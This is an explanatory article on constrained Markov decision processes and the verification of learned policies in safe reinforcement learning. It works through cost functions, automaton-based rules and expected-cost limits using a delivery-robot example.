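# Constrained Markov decision processes and the formal verification of learned policies

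## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which a decision-maker acts step by step under uncertainty, collects a reward, and has to keep one or more accumulated costs below fixed limits. The costs measure things the designer wants to keep low, such as collisions or battery use. Researchers use CMDPs mostly in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error without doing too much harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the CMDP the prevalent formalism of that field.

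The standard source is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its examples come from queues. The publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput.

Training shows at best that a system stayed within its cost limits in the episodes that were run. Formal verification tries to prove more than that, and whether it can depends a good deal on what the limits apply to.

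### States, actions and policies

A warehouse robot has three parcels to deliver. For each one, it can take a short route through an area where people work or a long route around it. A *state* is a description of the situation that is complete enough to determine the odds of what comes next. Here, it can consist of the number of parcels delivered so far and whether the last trip disturbed anyone. An *action* is a choice available to the robot in a state, in this case the short or long route. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next, which may be random. The short route usually leads to one more parcel delivered and nobody disturbed, but occasionally someone is in the way.

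The word "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. For this assumption to hold in a warehouse where a flat battery strands the robot, whoever writes the model has to include the battery's charge in the state.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In general it assigns probabilities: π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. One run of the task from start to end is an *episode*, and the record of it is a *trajectory* τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_H). The same policy can produce a different trajectory every time. In a model with finitely many states and actions, the probability of any one trajectory is a product:

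Pr(τ) = ρ(s_0) · π(a_0 | s_0) · P(s_1 | s_0, a_0) · … · π(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1}) · P(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

Here ρ gives the starting-state probabilities and P gives the transition probabilities. Every expected value below is an average over trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. The designer can change only the π factors, since the environment fixes ρ and P.

*Reinforcement learning* searches for a good policy by running episodes. After each step the learner receives a reward and, in a CMDP, one number for each cost, and it uses these to adjust the policy. It does not need an explicit description of P.

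### Learned policies and formal verification

A *learned policy* is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes. Its input describes the state, and its output determines the action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot whose network takes in laser distance readings and the direction of the goal, and outputs three numbers, one each for forward, left and right. The robot takes the action with the highest number. No engineer wrote the rule it follows, and nobody can work out that rule by reading the weights unless the network is small.

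*Formal verification* means proving or refuting a precisely stated property of a system, relative to a stated model of it. The model may cover the network alone or the network together with its surroundings. For the robot just described, the property could be that "forward" does not get the highest number for any sensor reading within a fixed distance of one that has an obstacle dead ahead. A verifier is a program that searches for either a proof that covers all those readings or a counterexample, which is a single reading at which the robot would drive forward. Testing can also find counterexamples, but no number of tests can prove the property when the readings form a continuum. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false in the model. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Soundness alone is easy to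 achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound.

### The definition

A CMDP with m costs and a finite horizon is an ordered list, or tuple:

(S, A, P, R, C_1, …, C_m, d_1, …, d_m, ρ, H)

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions. Either may be finite or continuous.
- P is the transition function: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after action a in state s. (For continuous states it is a probability distribution over s′.)
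- R is the reward function, with R(s, a) the reward for action a in state s.
- C_1 to C_m are the cost functions. Each assigns a non-negative number C_i(s, a) to a state and an action, and counts one kind of harm or resource use.
- d_1 to d_m are the cost limits, where d_i is the largest accumulated value of cost i that the designer accepts.
- ρ is the distribution of the starting state.
- H is the horizon, the fixed number of steps after which an episode ends.

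*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same definition, but its rewards and costs also depend on the next state, so a cost is written C_i(s, a, s′). This is useful when the harm depends on how a step turns out. Averaging over the next state, weighted by P, gives a function of s and a alone and leaves every expected total unchanged. However, it does change the spread of the totals. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 1 becomes a certain cost of 0.1.

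The expected reward of a policy over an episode, and its expected cost of each kind, are

J_R(π) = E[ R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ]

J_Ci(π) = E[ C_i(s_0, a_0) + C_i(s_1, a_1) + … + C_i(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ]

where E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. A policy is *feasible* if it meets every limit, and the feasible set is { π : J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i }. The constrained problem is then:

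maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, m

More reward is always better, but once a cost is under its limit, lowering it further has no benefit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some learning methods go wrong because they ignore this difference. A network trained on recorded trajectories to achieve a requested reward and a requested cost treats both as targets, and the resulting policies can exceed the cost limit, especially when the recordings contain few low-cost examples. Each limit must also be met separately, so using less battery does not permit an extra intrusion.

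The definition doesn't guarantee that a feasible policy exists. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that one does, as most authors do. The definition also doesn't cover the learning period, when a system may try many infeasible policies before it finds a feasible one. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the policy in use to be feasible in every training episode. For that they need a stronger assumption, that there is a policy that stays below the limit with some margin under every version of the dynamics they consider possible at the outset.

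### What a finite horizon changes

If a process never ends, its total cost can grow without bound. The usual solution is to multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. If no single cost exceeds c_max, the discounted total cannot exceed c_max / (1 − γ). Over H steps, the total cannot exceed H · c_max even without discounting, so *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) allows γ = 1 for finite episodes. An undiscounted limit is also easier to interpret, since a limit of 0.15 on intrusions means an average of at most 0.15 intrusions per episode. With γ = 0.99, an intrusion at step 100 would count for about a third as much as one at the start, which seems hard to justify when the cost represents harm to people.

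Discounting also changes the scale of the total cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated robots, a horizon of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost of an episode. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step. Its undiscounted total is 25, exactly at the limit, but its discounted total with γ = 0.99 is only about 2.5. Applying the limit of 25 to the discounted total would allow such a policy ten times as much cost.

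Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, point out that most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning limit an undiscounted sum over a finite episode, while the usual algorithms for neural-network policies predict the effect of an update with a formula for infinite, discounted processes. Setting γ to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the formula divides by 1 − γ. In a toy environment where the cost depends only on the agent's position along a line, the prediction error could exceed the true change in accumulated cost. Dai and colleagues were proposing a replacement, so they had reason to pick a case where the formula does badly, but the mismatch they describe persists. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming tested still train their value estimates on discounted targets and are then evaluated on undiscounted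 totals.

A deadline can also make the best action depend on how many steps remain. A robot with a hundred trips ahead of it may do well to stop and recharge, but the same robot, in the same place with the same charge, gains nothing by recharging before its last trip. A finite-horizon policy is therefore generally a sequence of rules π_0, …, π_{H−1}, one for each step, and π denotes the whole sequence. This holds even when the transitions and rewards are the same at every step, as in the model of *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets them vary from step to step.

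In an ordinary discounted process without an end, the future looks the same from every step, and *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a proof that there is always an optimal rule that stays the same over time. Kushwaha and colleagues report that Altman proved a similar result for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions, except that the rule may have to choose between actions at random.

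The optimal policy in an episodic task may depend on the time step. Agnihotri and colleagues write that it always does, which is too strong, because the step doesn't matter if one action is best in every state at every step. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge the dependence but omit the step from their notation for brevity. This does little harm, because the step can be made part of the state. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mentions the standard way to do this, which is to make a separate copy of each state for each time step. The resulting state space is roughly H times as large. The delivery robot doesn't need these copies, since its state already contains the number of parcels delivered.

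Every episode ends after at most H steps. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, end an episode at the first safety violation, at the goal or at a timeout. A modeller can still keep H fixed by sending a finished episode into an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which yields no further reward or cost. Ending episodes early can affect their total cost, however. If each violation costs 1 and the first one ends the episode, a robot that crashes at once has a total cost of 1, while one that brushes past obstacles for a thousand steps in a task without that rule may accumulate a cost in the hundreds. The fixed end is convenient for verification because any question about an episode concerns a known, finite number of steps.

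### How published definitions differ

Papers differ in what they include in the tuple, and even more in their notation. The limit, for example, is written as d, b, κ, l, α or θ. Many of these differences are cosmetic, but some change the problem.

Whether to include the limit in the tuple is mostly a matter of taste. Tetteh and Fleming include it. Bai and colleagues leave it out because they want to train a single policy that a user can run under different limits, so they treat the limit as a setting rather than part of the task. Dai and colleagues use an ordinary Markov decision process and a separate set of pairs, each containing a cost function and its limit. A verifier can work with any of these definitions as long as the limit's value is specified.

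Definitions differ more substantially in what they add up. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) includes several costs, several limits and the starting distribution in the tuple. Replacing its discount factor with a horizon and removing the discounting from the sums gives the definition above. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a version that limits the long-run average cost per step, so the definition does not depend on the length of the run.

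Many papers restrict the cost of a step to 0 or 1. He et al. assign a cost of 1 whenever the robot is within a danger distance of an obstacle, and end the episode at a second, smaller distance that counts as a collision. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, a step costs 1 if the simulated robot exceeds a speed threshold, so the limit of 25 allows, on average, 25 speeding steps in 1,000. Their navigation tasks add up several such signals, so a single step can cost more than 1. Berducci and Grosu use one 0/1 cost for each safety requirement. A cart that balances a pole, for instance, has separate costs for dropping the pole, hitting an obstacle with it and leaving the track.

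Other papers group the costs together. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) writes m costs as one function whose value is a vector with m entries, and *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* writes them as the columns of a matrix, with a vector of limits. Both notations represent m separate inequalities. Limiting the sum of the costs would be a different constraint, because the sum can stay the same while intrusions rise and battery use falls.

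| Source | Tuple, in the source's letters | What it adds up | Where the limit stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | (S, A, P, r, c, ρ_0, H, d) | plain sums, at most H steps | inside |
| Bai and colleagues | (S, A, T, r, c, μ, H) | plain sums over H steps | outside, as κ |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | (S, A, P, r, {c^(i)}, γ) | discounted sums | outside, as d_i |
| Berducci and Grosu | (S, A, p, R, C, γ, d) | discounted sums, in episodes of length T | inside |
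| He and colleagues | (S, A, P, R, C, γ) | discounted reward, plain cost | outside, as b |
| *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* | (X, A, c, g, p, γ, χ) | discounted sums | outside |

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a variant in which every state s has its own limit θ(s). After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from the current state onward must stay within that state's limit. An ordinary CMDP limits expected cost only from the start of the episode, so a policy can be feasible and still incur very high costs in some branches, provided those branches are rare enough.

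### The robot with three deliveries

The delivery robot makes H = 3 deliveries. A state is a pair (k, z), where k is the number of parcels delivered and z is 1 if the last trip caused an intrusion into the human zone and 0 otherwise. The episode starts in (0, 0), and seven states can occur. From any state with k below 3, the short route leads to (k + 1, 1) with probability 0.1 and to (k + 1, 0) with probability 0.9. The long route always leads to (k + 1, 0).

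The short route earns 10 and the long route 6. The first cost, C_1, is 1 for each intrusion, so it depends on the next state. The second, C_2, is 1 for each long route, because the detour uses one unit of battery. The limits are d_1 = 0.15 and d_2 = 2.

Suppose the robot goes short without incident, then long, then short again and gets in somebody's way. The episode earns a reward of 26, with one intrusion and one battery unit. Any episode with an intrusion exceeds 0.15, but the limit applies to the average over episodes, so one such episode does not violate it.

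To get the averages, let X be the number of short routes in an episode and x its expected value. The robot takes 3 − X long routes, so it earns 10X + 6(3 − X) = 18 + 4X. Taking expected values on both sides gives

J_R = 18 + 4x

For the intrusions, let p_t be the probability that the robot goes short on trip t, so that x = p_0 + p_1 + p_2. Trip t then causes an intrusion with probability 0.1 · p_t, and the three trips together give

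J_C1 = 0.1x

This holds even if the robot changes its plans after an intrusion, since expected values add up whether or not the trips are independent. Battery use is the expected number of long routes:

J_C2 = 3 − x

So the reward and both costs depend on the policy only through x. A policy that takes the short route only on the first trip has x = 1, and so does one that chooses it at random with probability 1/3 before each trip. Any value of x from 0 to 3 is possible.

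The two simplest policies both fail. Always going short (x = 3) earns 30 but causes 0.3 intrusions per episode on average, twice the limit. Always going long (x = 0) disturbs nobody, earns 18, and uses three battery units where the limit is two. A feasible policy has to mix the routes, and the constrained problem, which the methods for finite, known models can solve exactly, comes down to one variable:

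maximise 18 + 4x subject to 0.1x ≤ 0.15, 3 − x ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 3

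## How does a safety requirement become a cost function?

A safety requirement usually begins as a sentence, such as "don't get in people's way". A CMDP needs a number for every state and action, and several cost functions may fit the same sentence. The simplest one divides the states into safe and unsafe ones:

C(s, a) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

An *indicator cost* is 1 for each step spent in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, so its total over an episode is the number of unsafe steps. Two policies with the same expected total can therefore differ in how often their episodes are unsafe. A robot that hits a wall in one episode out of a hundred and stays stuck against it for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5 per episode. So does a robot that brushes the wall for a single step in every second episode. Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable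 Intelligent Systems*, trains a simulated colonoscopy capsule with a cost of 1 whenever it touches the colon wall, and notes that one collision can add a lot of cost if the capsule stays in contact.

Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the total by the number of steps and calls the result the probability of violating the requirement. More exactly, it is the probability that a randomly chosen step violates the requirement. If every 1,000-step episode contains ten violations, this probability is 1%, even though every episode violates the requirement.

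An episode of H steps passes through H + 1 states, so a cost that depends on the state the agent leaves at each step misses the last one. If the delivery robot incurred a cost for leaving a state with z = 1, an intrusion on the third trip would never count, and always going short would appear to cause 0.2 intrusions per episode instead of 0.3. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assigns the cost to the state the agent enters and adds a separate cost for the starting state.

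### Charging once per episode

A designer who cares about whether an episode is ever unsafe can charge for the first violation only. This requires a flag in the state, which starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 at the first violation. The cost is 1 on the step that switches the flag and 0 on every other step. An episode then has a total cost of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

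J_C(π) = Pr(at least one violation during the episode)

The right-hand side is the violation probability. For the robot that always goes short, it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, slightly less than the expected number of intrusions, 0.3, because some episodes contain more than one. Ending the episode at the first violation has the same effect without a flag. With discounting, the equality no longer holds, because a first violation at step t would count for only γ^t.

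The once-only cost does not increase after the first violation, so it gives a policy no reason to avoid further ones. If a robot disturbs someone on its first trip, taking the short route twice more adds nothing to this cost. If every disturbed person matters, the count is the better translation. A designer who cares both whether any violation occurs and how many occur can include both costs.

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the violation probability, which can't exceed that number because every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) express this in terms of the share of time spent in the safe set. If the expected safe share of an episode with T + 1 states is at least 1 − δ/(T + 1), the whole episode stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ.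 However, a low violation probability doesn't guarantee a low expected count. The robot that gets stuck against the wall has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5, so it would exceed a limit of 0.01 on the count.

Being this strict may reduce the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent every possible policy, the loss is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the value that the optimisation assigns to safe time. They suggest that researchers usually limit accumulated costs because training needs a gradient, a formula for how a small change in the network's weights alters the quantity in question, and none was readily available for the violation probability. The flag avoids this problem because the violation probability is an ordinary expected cost in the enlarged state space.

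### Rules about order and history

Some requirements concern a sequence of events. Suppose the warehouse allows an occasional intrusion but not intrusions in two consecutive deliveries. No single delivery can break this rule, so the cost has to depend on whether the previous delivery had an intrusion.

The general method starts by writing the rule in a formal language, which specifies exactly which sequences are allowed. One such language is *temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with words such as "always" and "next". If i stands for an intrusion, the rule is "always not (i and next i)". *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) notes that every temporal-logic constraint splits into a safety part (something must never happen) and a liveness part (something must happen). With a fixed horizon, the designer can enforce the liveness part by adding a cost at the last step if the required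 event hasn't happened.

The next step is to turn the rule into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a few internal states that takes in one symbol at a time. Here, the symbol after each delivery is i for an intrusion or n for none. The automaton needs three states:

| Automaton state | Next state after n | Next state after i |
|---|---|---|
| q_0: no intrusion on the last trip | q_0 | q_1 |
| q_1: intrusion on the last trip | q_0 | q_2 |
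| q_2: rule broken | q_2 | q_2 |

The automaton state then joins the CMDP state, which becomes a pair (s, q). The result is a *product* of the CMDP and the automaton. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) gives its transition rule:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the symbol for s′ takes the automaton from q to q′, and 0 otherwise

The automaton adds no randomness. The product has at most as many states as the two sizes multiplied together, and often fewer. The delivery robot has seven states and the automaton has three, but only ten of the 21 pairs can occur. A learning program doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can update q after each step.

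Finally, the designer puts a cost of 1 on every transition into q_2 from another automaton state. For a robot that always takes the short route, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Deliveries made | q_0 | q_1 | q_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.09 | 0.019 |

The expected cost is 0.01 at the second delivery plus 0.009 at the third. The total of 0.019 is the violation probability.

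To count every repeat, the designer drops q_2, lets an intrusion in q_1 lead back to q_1, and puts the cost on that transition. Each of the two pairs of consecutive deliveries has a probability of 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01 of being a repeat, so the expected cost is 0.02. This is 0.001 more than the earlier 0.019 because an episode with three intrusions contains two repeats but counts as only one unsafe episode. In the original automaton, putting the cost on being in q_2, rather than on entering it, would give an expected cost of 0.01 + 0.019 = 0.029, because an episode that broke the rule at the second delivery would incur the cost again at the third. The rule and the automaton are the same as in the 0.019 case, so a cost limit means little unless the designer specifies which states or transitions incur the cost.

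The policy also needs access to the automaton state. If the robot must never break this rule, and its other limits are ignored, it can take the short route except straight after an intrusion and earn 29.24 on average. A policy based only on the number of parcels delivered could earn at most 26, by taking the short route, then the long, then the short.

The same construction can handle deadlines. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the time step to the product and computes, for each state, a lower bound on the probability of still satisfying the rule in the time left. The learner may take only actions that keep this bound high enough, so every training episode satisfies the rule with at least the required probability. Computing the bound requires some prior knowledge of which transitions are sufficiently likely.

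### An early test of automaton costs

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combined automata with the learning algorithms of the time. Their cost function translates each transition into a symbol, uses that symbol to move the automaton to its next state, and assigns a cost to that state. The network also receives the automaton state. For Atari games, they wrote rules such as "no dithering", which forbids moving left, right, left, right or the reverse, and "no overactuating", which forbids four moves in a row in the same direction.

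Overactuating violations fell from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps in the game Breakout, and from 9.74 to 2.71 in Seaquest, when each violation carried a small penalty. The average score rose in Breakout and fell in Seaquest, but scores varied too much for either change to be meaningful.

Quint and colleagues also tried a filter that looks one step ahead in the automaton. If an action would break the rule, the filter substitutes the network's next choice. With the filter running there were no violations, as expected, because these rules always left at least one permitted action. In Space Invaders, they trained a network with the filter and then removed it. That network overactuated 14.62 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for a network trained without any rule. Presumably the network trained with the filter had never needed to learn the rule. A proof about the filtered system would therefore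 not apply to the network alone.

Their other main test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, with expected cost limited to 25. They report that adding the automaton state was strictly better in 6 of 12 tasks, meaning at least as good on both reward and cost and better on one of them. That count uses the cost accumulated over all of training. Their figures give 4 if cost means violations at the end of training. The rule in these tasks also depended little on history, since the automaton's input was the distance to the nearest hazard, divided into ten levels. The result is therefore weak evidence about rules that concern the order of events.

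### Several requirements, several costs

It can be tempting to add the costs for different requirements together and set one limit. The delivery robot shows what can go wrong. Its expected intrusions are 0.1x and its expected battery use is 3 − x, where x is the expected number of short routes. The separate limits of 0.15 and 2 confine x to the range from 1 to 1.5. Adding the costs and the limits gives

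0.1x + (3 − x) ≤ 2.15

which allows any x from about 0.94 up to 3. Always going short now counts as acceptable and earns the most, although it causes twice the permitted number of intrusions. The battery it saves pays for the people it disturbs.

Giving intrusions more weight doesn't fix this. With a weight of 10, the terms in x cancel and the constraint rules out nothing. With a weight of 20, the constraint becomes x ≤ 2, which still allows 0.2 intrusions per episode and no longer limits battery use to 2. No weight can restore both limits, because a single inequality can bound x from above or below, but not both.

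Corsi reviews studies that found similar problems with putting penalties in the reward. In one, state-of-the-art algorithms struggled to find good policies once the reward contained more than three behavioural requirements. According to another, a penalty weight can take any value and is hard to interpret, while a limit relates directly to the requirement. Adding several costs together means choosing such weights again.

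Summing costs also makes a verification result less informative. If the total is too high, it's unclear which requirement failed, and even if the total is low enough, one of them may still have failed. Rules with separate automata can share one enlarged state while keeping separate costs, but two automata with three states each can multiply the number of states by up to nine.

### Errors of translation

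A cost function can be correct and still be hard to learn from. An indicator cost is 0 until the agent enters an unsafe state, so the agent learns where the boundary is by crossing it. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, show another effect in a small grid world where an agent must cross an island without entering the water. Early penalties made the agent so cautious that it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal. They then replaced this distance, which a real system wouldn't have, with a learned estimate of how many steps remain before an unsafe state. Both changes affect only what the agent observes, so the cost function and the requirement it expresses stay the same.

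Quint and colleagues changed the cost itself, in a way meant to leave the best policy unchanged. They gave each automaton state q a potential Φ(q), which is higher when a violation tends to follow soon, and added β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)) to the cost of each transition from q to q′. Here β sets the size of the extra term. Moving towards a violation costs something, and moving away gives a refund. Over an episode of H steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total changes by

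β(γ^H Φ(q_H) − Φ(q_0))

This is a small amount, but it isn't always zero. A verifier should therefore check the limit against the original cost.

Distance-based costs usually change the requirement. If the cost depends on being close to a person, a robot incurs it while waiting beside them, but may incur none while approaching fast from just outside the threshold. Other measures grade the violation itself. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) covers rules that may be impossible to satisfy in full, and bases the cost of a transition on how badly it breaks the rule. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) multiplies a distance between states by a distance between actions, and makes the result negative for violations and positive for satisfaction. A signed score can help training, but it would make a poor accumulated cost because satisfying the rule by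 a wide margin at one step could cancel a violation at another. Requiring non-negative costs, as in the definition above, prevents this, but Quint and colleagues and many others allow a cost to be any real number.

The most serious error is to leave out part of the requirement. Corsi points out that a cost on forbidden states can't express a rule about combinations of state and action, or about sequences. A cost that counts only collisions stays at zero when a robot forces people to jump aside. Training and verification won't reveal the omission, because both start from the cost function as written.

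### Measuring unsafe decisions near unsafe states

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces the indicator cost with a measure of what the network would do in similar situations. It starts from properties of the network's inputs and outputs, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". The condition defines a region of inputs. Here, the front laser reading is between 0 and 0.05 on a scale up to 1, and the other readings and the position of the goal can be anything. The threshold is based on the robot's speed, which determines how much room it needs to turn away. The *violation* is the share of the region in which the network chooses the forbidden action. If it would go forward in a third of the region, the violation is one third, even if the robot hasn't hit anything.

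The formal verification tool ProVe can compute this share, but it took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Marchesini and colleagues instead draw random inputs from the region, run the network on them and count the forbidden choices. On ten partly trained networks and three properties, ProVe gave an average violation of 76.53%. Sampling gave 76.00% with 100 inputs and 76.17% with 10,000, in about 0.06 seconds or less. All the sampled averages were slightly lower than the formal ones, and at 10,000 inputs the gap looks too large to be chance. A gap this small is harmless in a training signal, but sampling can't prove that a network satisfies a property.

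During training, they subtract the violation from the reward. It acts as a penalty, with no limit attached. They compared this method with three others, all based on PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies: plain PPO, PPO with a penalty for each collision, and Lagrangian PPO, which enforces a cost limit. The task was to steer a small wheeled robot to a goal without a map, using eleven laser readings and the direction and distance of the goal. In most of the reported tests the robot could drive straight through obstacles at a cost, so there was a real temptation to do so. These are the averages in a larger arena that the policies had not seen in training:

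| Method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The violation penalty beat the collision penalty on every measure, with about 30% less collision cost. It was about as safe as Lagrangian PPO but produced three times as many successes. The limit for Lagrangian PPO was the average cost of the collision-penalty version, which seems fair, though a different limit might have led to a better compromise.

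Marchesini and colleagues then ran ProVe on the trained networks from two training arenas. Summed over the three properties, the violation penalty gave the lowest value in both. With fixed obstacles, its total was 1.11, against 1.21 for both the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO. With moving obstacles, its total was 0.31, against 0.44 for the collision penalty and 0.37 for Lagrangian PPO. This comparison favours the violation penalty, their own method, because it had trained on an estimate of the quantity that ProVe measured, so the collision costs are better evidence. On the "do not go forward" property, however, Lagrangian PPO did best in both arenas, perhaps partly because it hadn't learned to navigate well among moving obstacles.

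On average, fewer than one hand-written property applied to each collision during training, so some collisions were not covered by any property. Marchesini and colleagues therefore generated an extra property after each unsafe event, consisting of a small region around the state and the action that had caused the event. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a procedure that collects properties from an ordinary cost signal and merges similar ones. The indicator cost still triggers the collection, so whatever it omits will also be missing from the collected properties.

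*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025), the journal successor, combines both ideas and adds probabilistic guarantees on the sampling error. It reports fewer visits to unsafe states and better performance than existing methods, on standard benchmarks and in navigation tasks with real robots. Marzari's thesis, which also describes this work, addresses a theoretical difficulty. The violation at a state depends on what the network would do throughout the surrounding region, so it changes whenever training changes the network, even if the state and action stay the same. It is therefore not a cost function C(s, a), and the thesis adds information to the state to deal with this.

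## What does a limit on expected cost promise?

The delivery robot's limits allow any x from 1 to 1.5, where x is the expected number of short routes. Reward rises with x, so the best choice is x = 1.5, with J_R = 24, J_C1 = 0.15 and J_C2 = 1.5. Many policies reach these values and are equally good in the CMDP. Their episodes can be very different, because a limit on expected cost applies only to the average over episodes.

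### Three policies with the same averages

Policy A takes the short route first, tosses a fair coin to choose the second route, and takes the long route last. Policy B tosses a coin before every trip. Policy C tosses one coin at the start and takes the same route three times. (To follow policy C the robot has to remember the toss, so its state needs one more entry.)

Suppose the battery holds two units, so that a third long route strands the robot. Under policy A the robot takes one or two long routes, so it is never stranded. Under policy B it is stranded if all three tosses come up "long", which has probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Under policy C a single toss decides all three routes, so the probability of stranding is 0.5.

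The probability of at least one intrusion is one minus the probability that all three trips pass without one. Under policy A, the probability of no intrusion is 0.9 on the first trip, 1 − 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.95 on the second and 1 on the third, so at least one intrusion occurs with probability 1 − 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.145. Under policy B, the probability of no intrusion is 0.95 on every trip, which gives 1 − 0.95³ = 0.1426. Policy C goes short on all three trips in half of its episodes and on none in the other half, which gives 0.5 · (1 − 0.9³) = 0.1355.

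| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Expected intrusions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Expected battery use | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of using more than 2 units | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least one intrusion | 0.145 | 0.1426 | 0.1355 |
| Probability of two or more intrusions | 0.005 | 0.0073 | 0.014 |

Policy C is by far the worst for the battery, but it disturbs somebody in the fewest episodes. Its intrusions are concentrated in those episodes, which more often contain several. Policy C also mixes two policies, "always short" and "always long", so every episode follows a policy that would violate the CMDP's constraints on its own.

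The imbalance can be much larger. *BCPPO* (2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of L in the rest. Its expected cost is 0.05L, so L could be as high as 500 under a limit of 25.

The same can happen without a coin toss. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for a simulated double pendulum that moves deterministically but starts from varying positions. They used two standard methods for limiting expected cost: a Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each update of the network within the limit. The controllers did the task well from some starting positions and kept the cost low from others. The average cost met the limit, but some episodes resembled those of a controller trained without one.

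### From an average to a probability

An expected limit does give some control over bad episodes. If C is the total cost of an episode and can't be negative, *Markov's inequality* holds for every a > 0:

Pr(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a

Episodes that cost at least a contribute at least a · Pr(C ≥ a) to the average, and the other episodes can't offset this. For the robot, using more than two units means using three, so the probability of doing so is at most 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Policy C attains this bound, so no better bound can follow from the average alone.

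A designer could choose a limit on expected cost that guarantees the desired probability. By Markov's inequality, limiting expected battery use to 0.15 units keeps the chance of a stranded robot at or below 0.05. The robot would then have to take 2.85 short routes and cause 0.285 intrusions on average, nearly twice the number of intrusions the first limit permits. Tightening the limit on expected cost is therefore a sound way to control the tail, but it can rule out good policies such as Policy A, which never strands the robot but uses 1.5 units on average.

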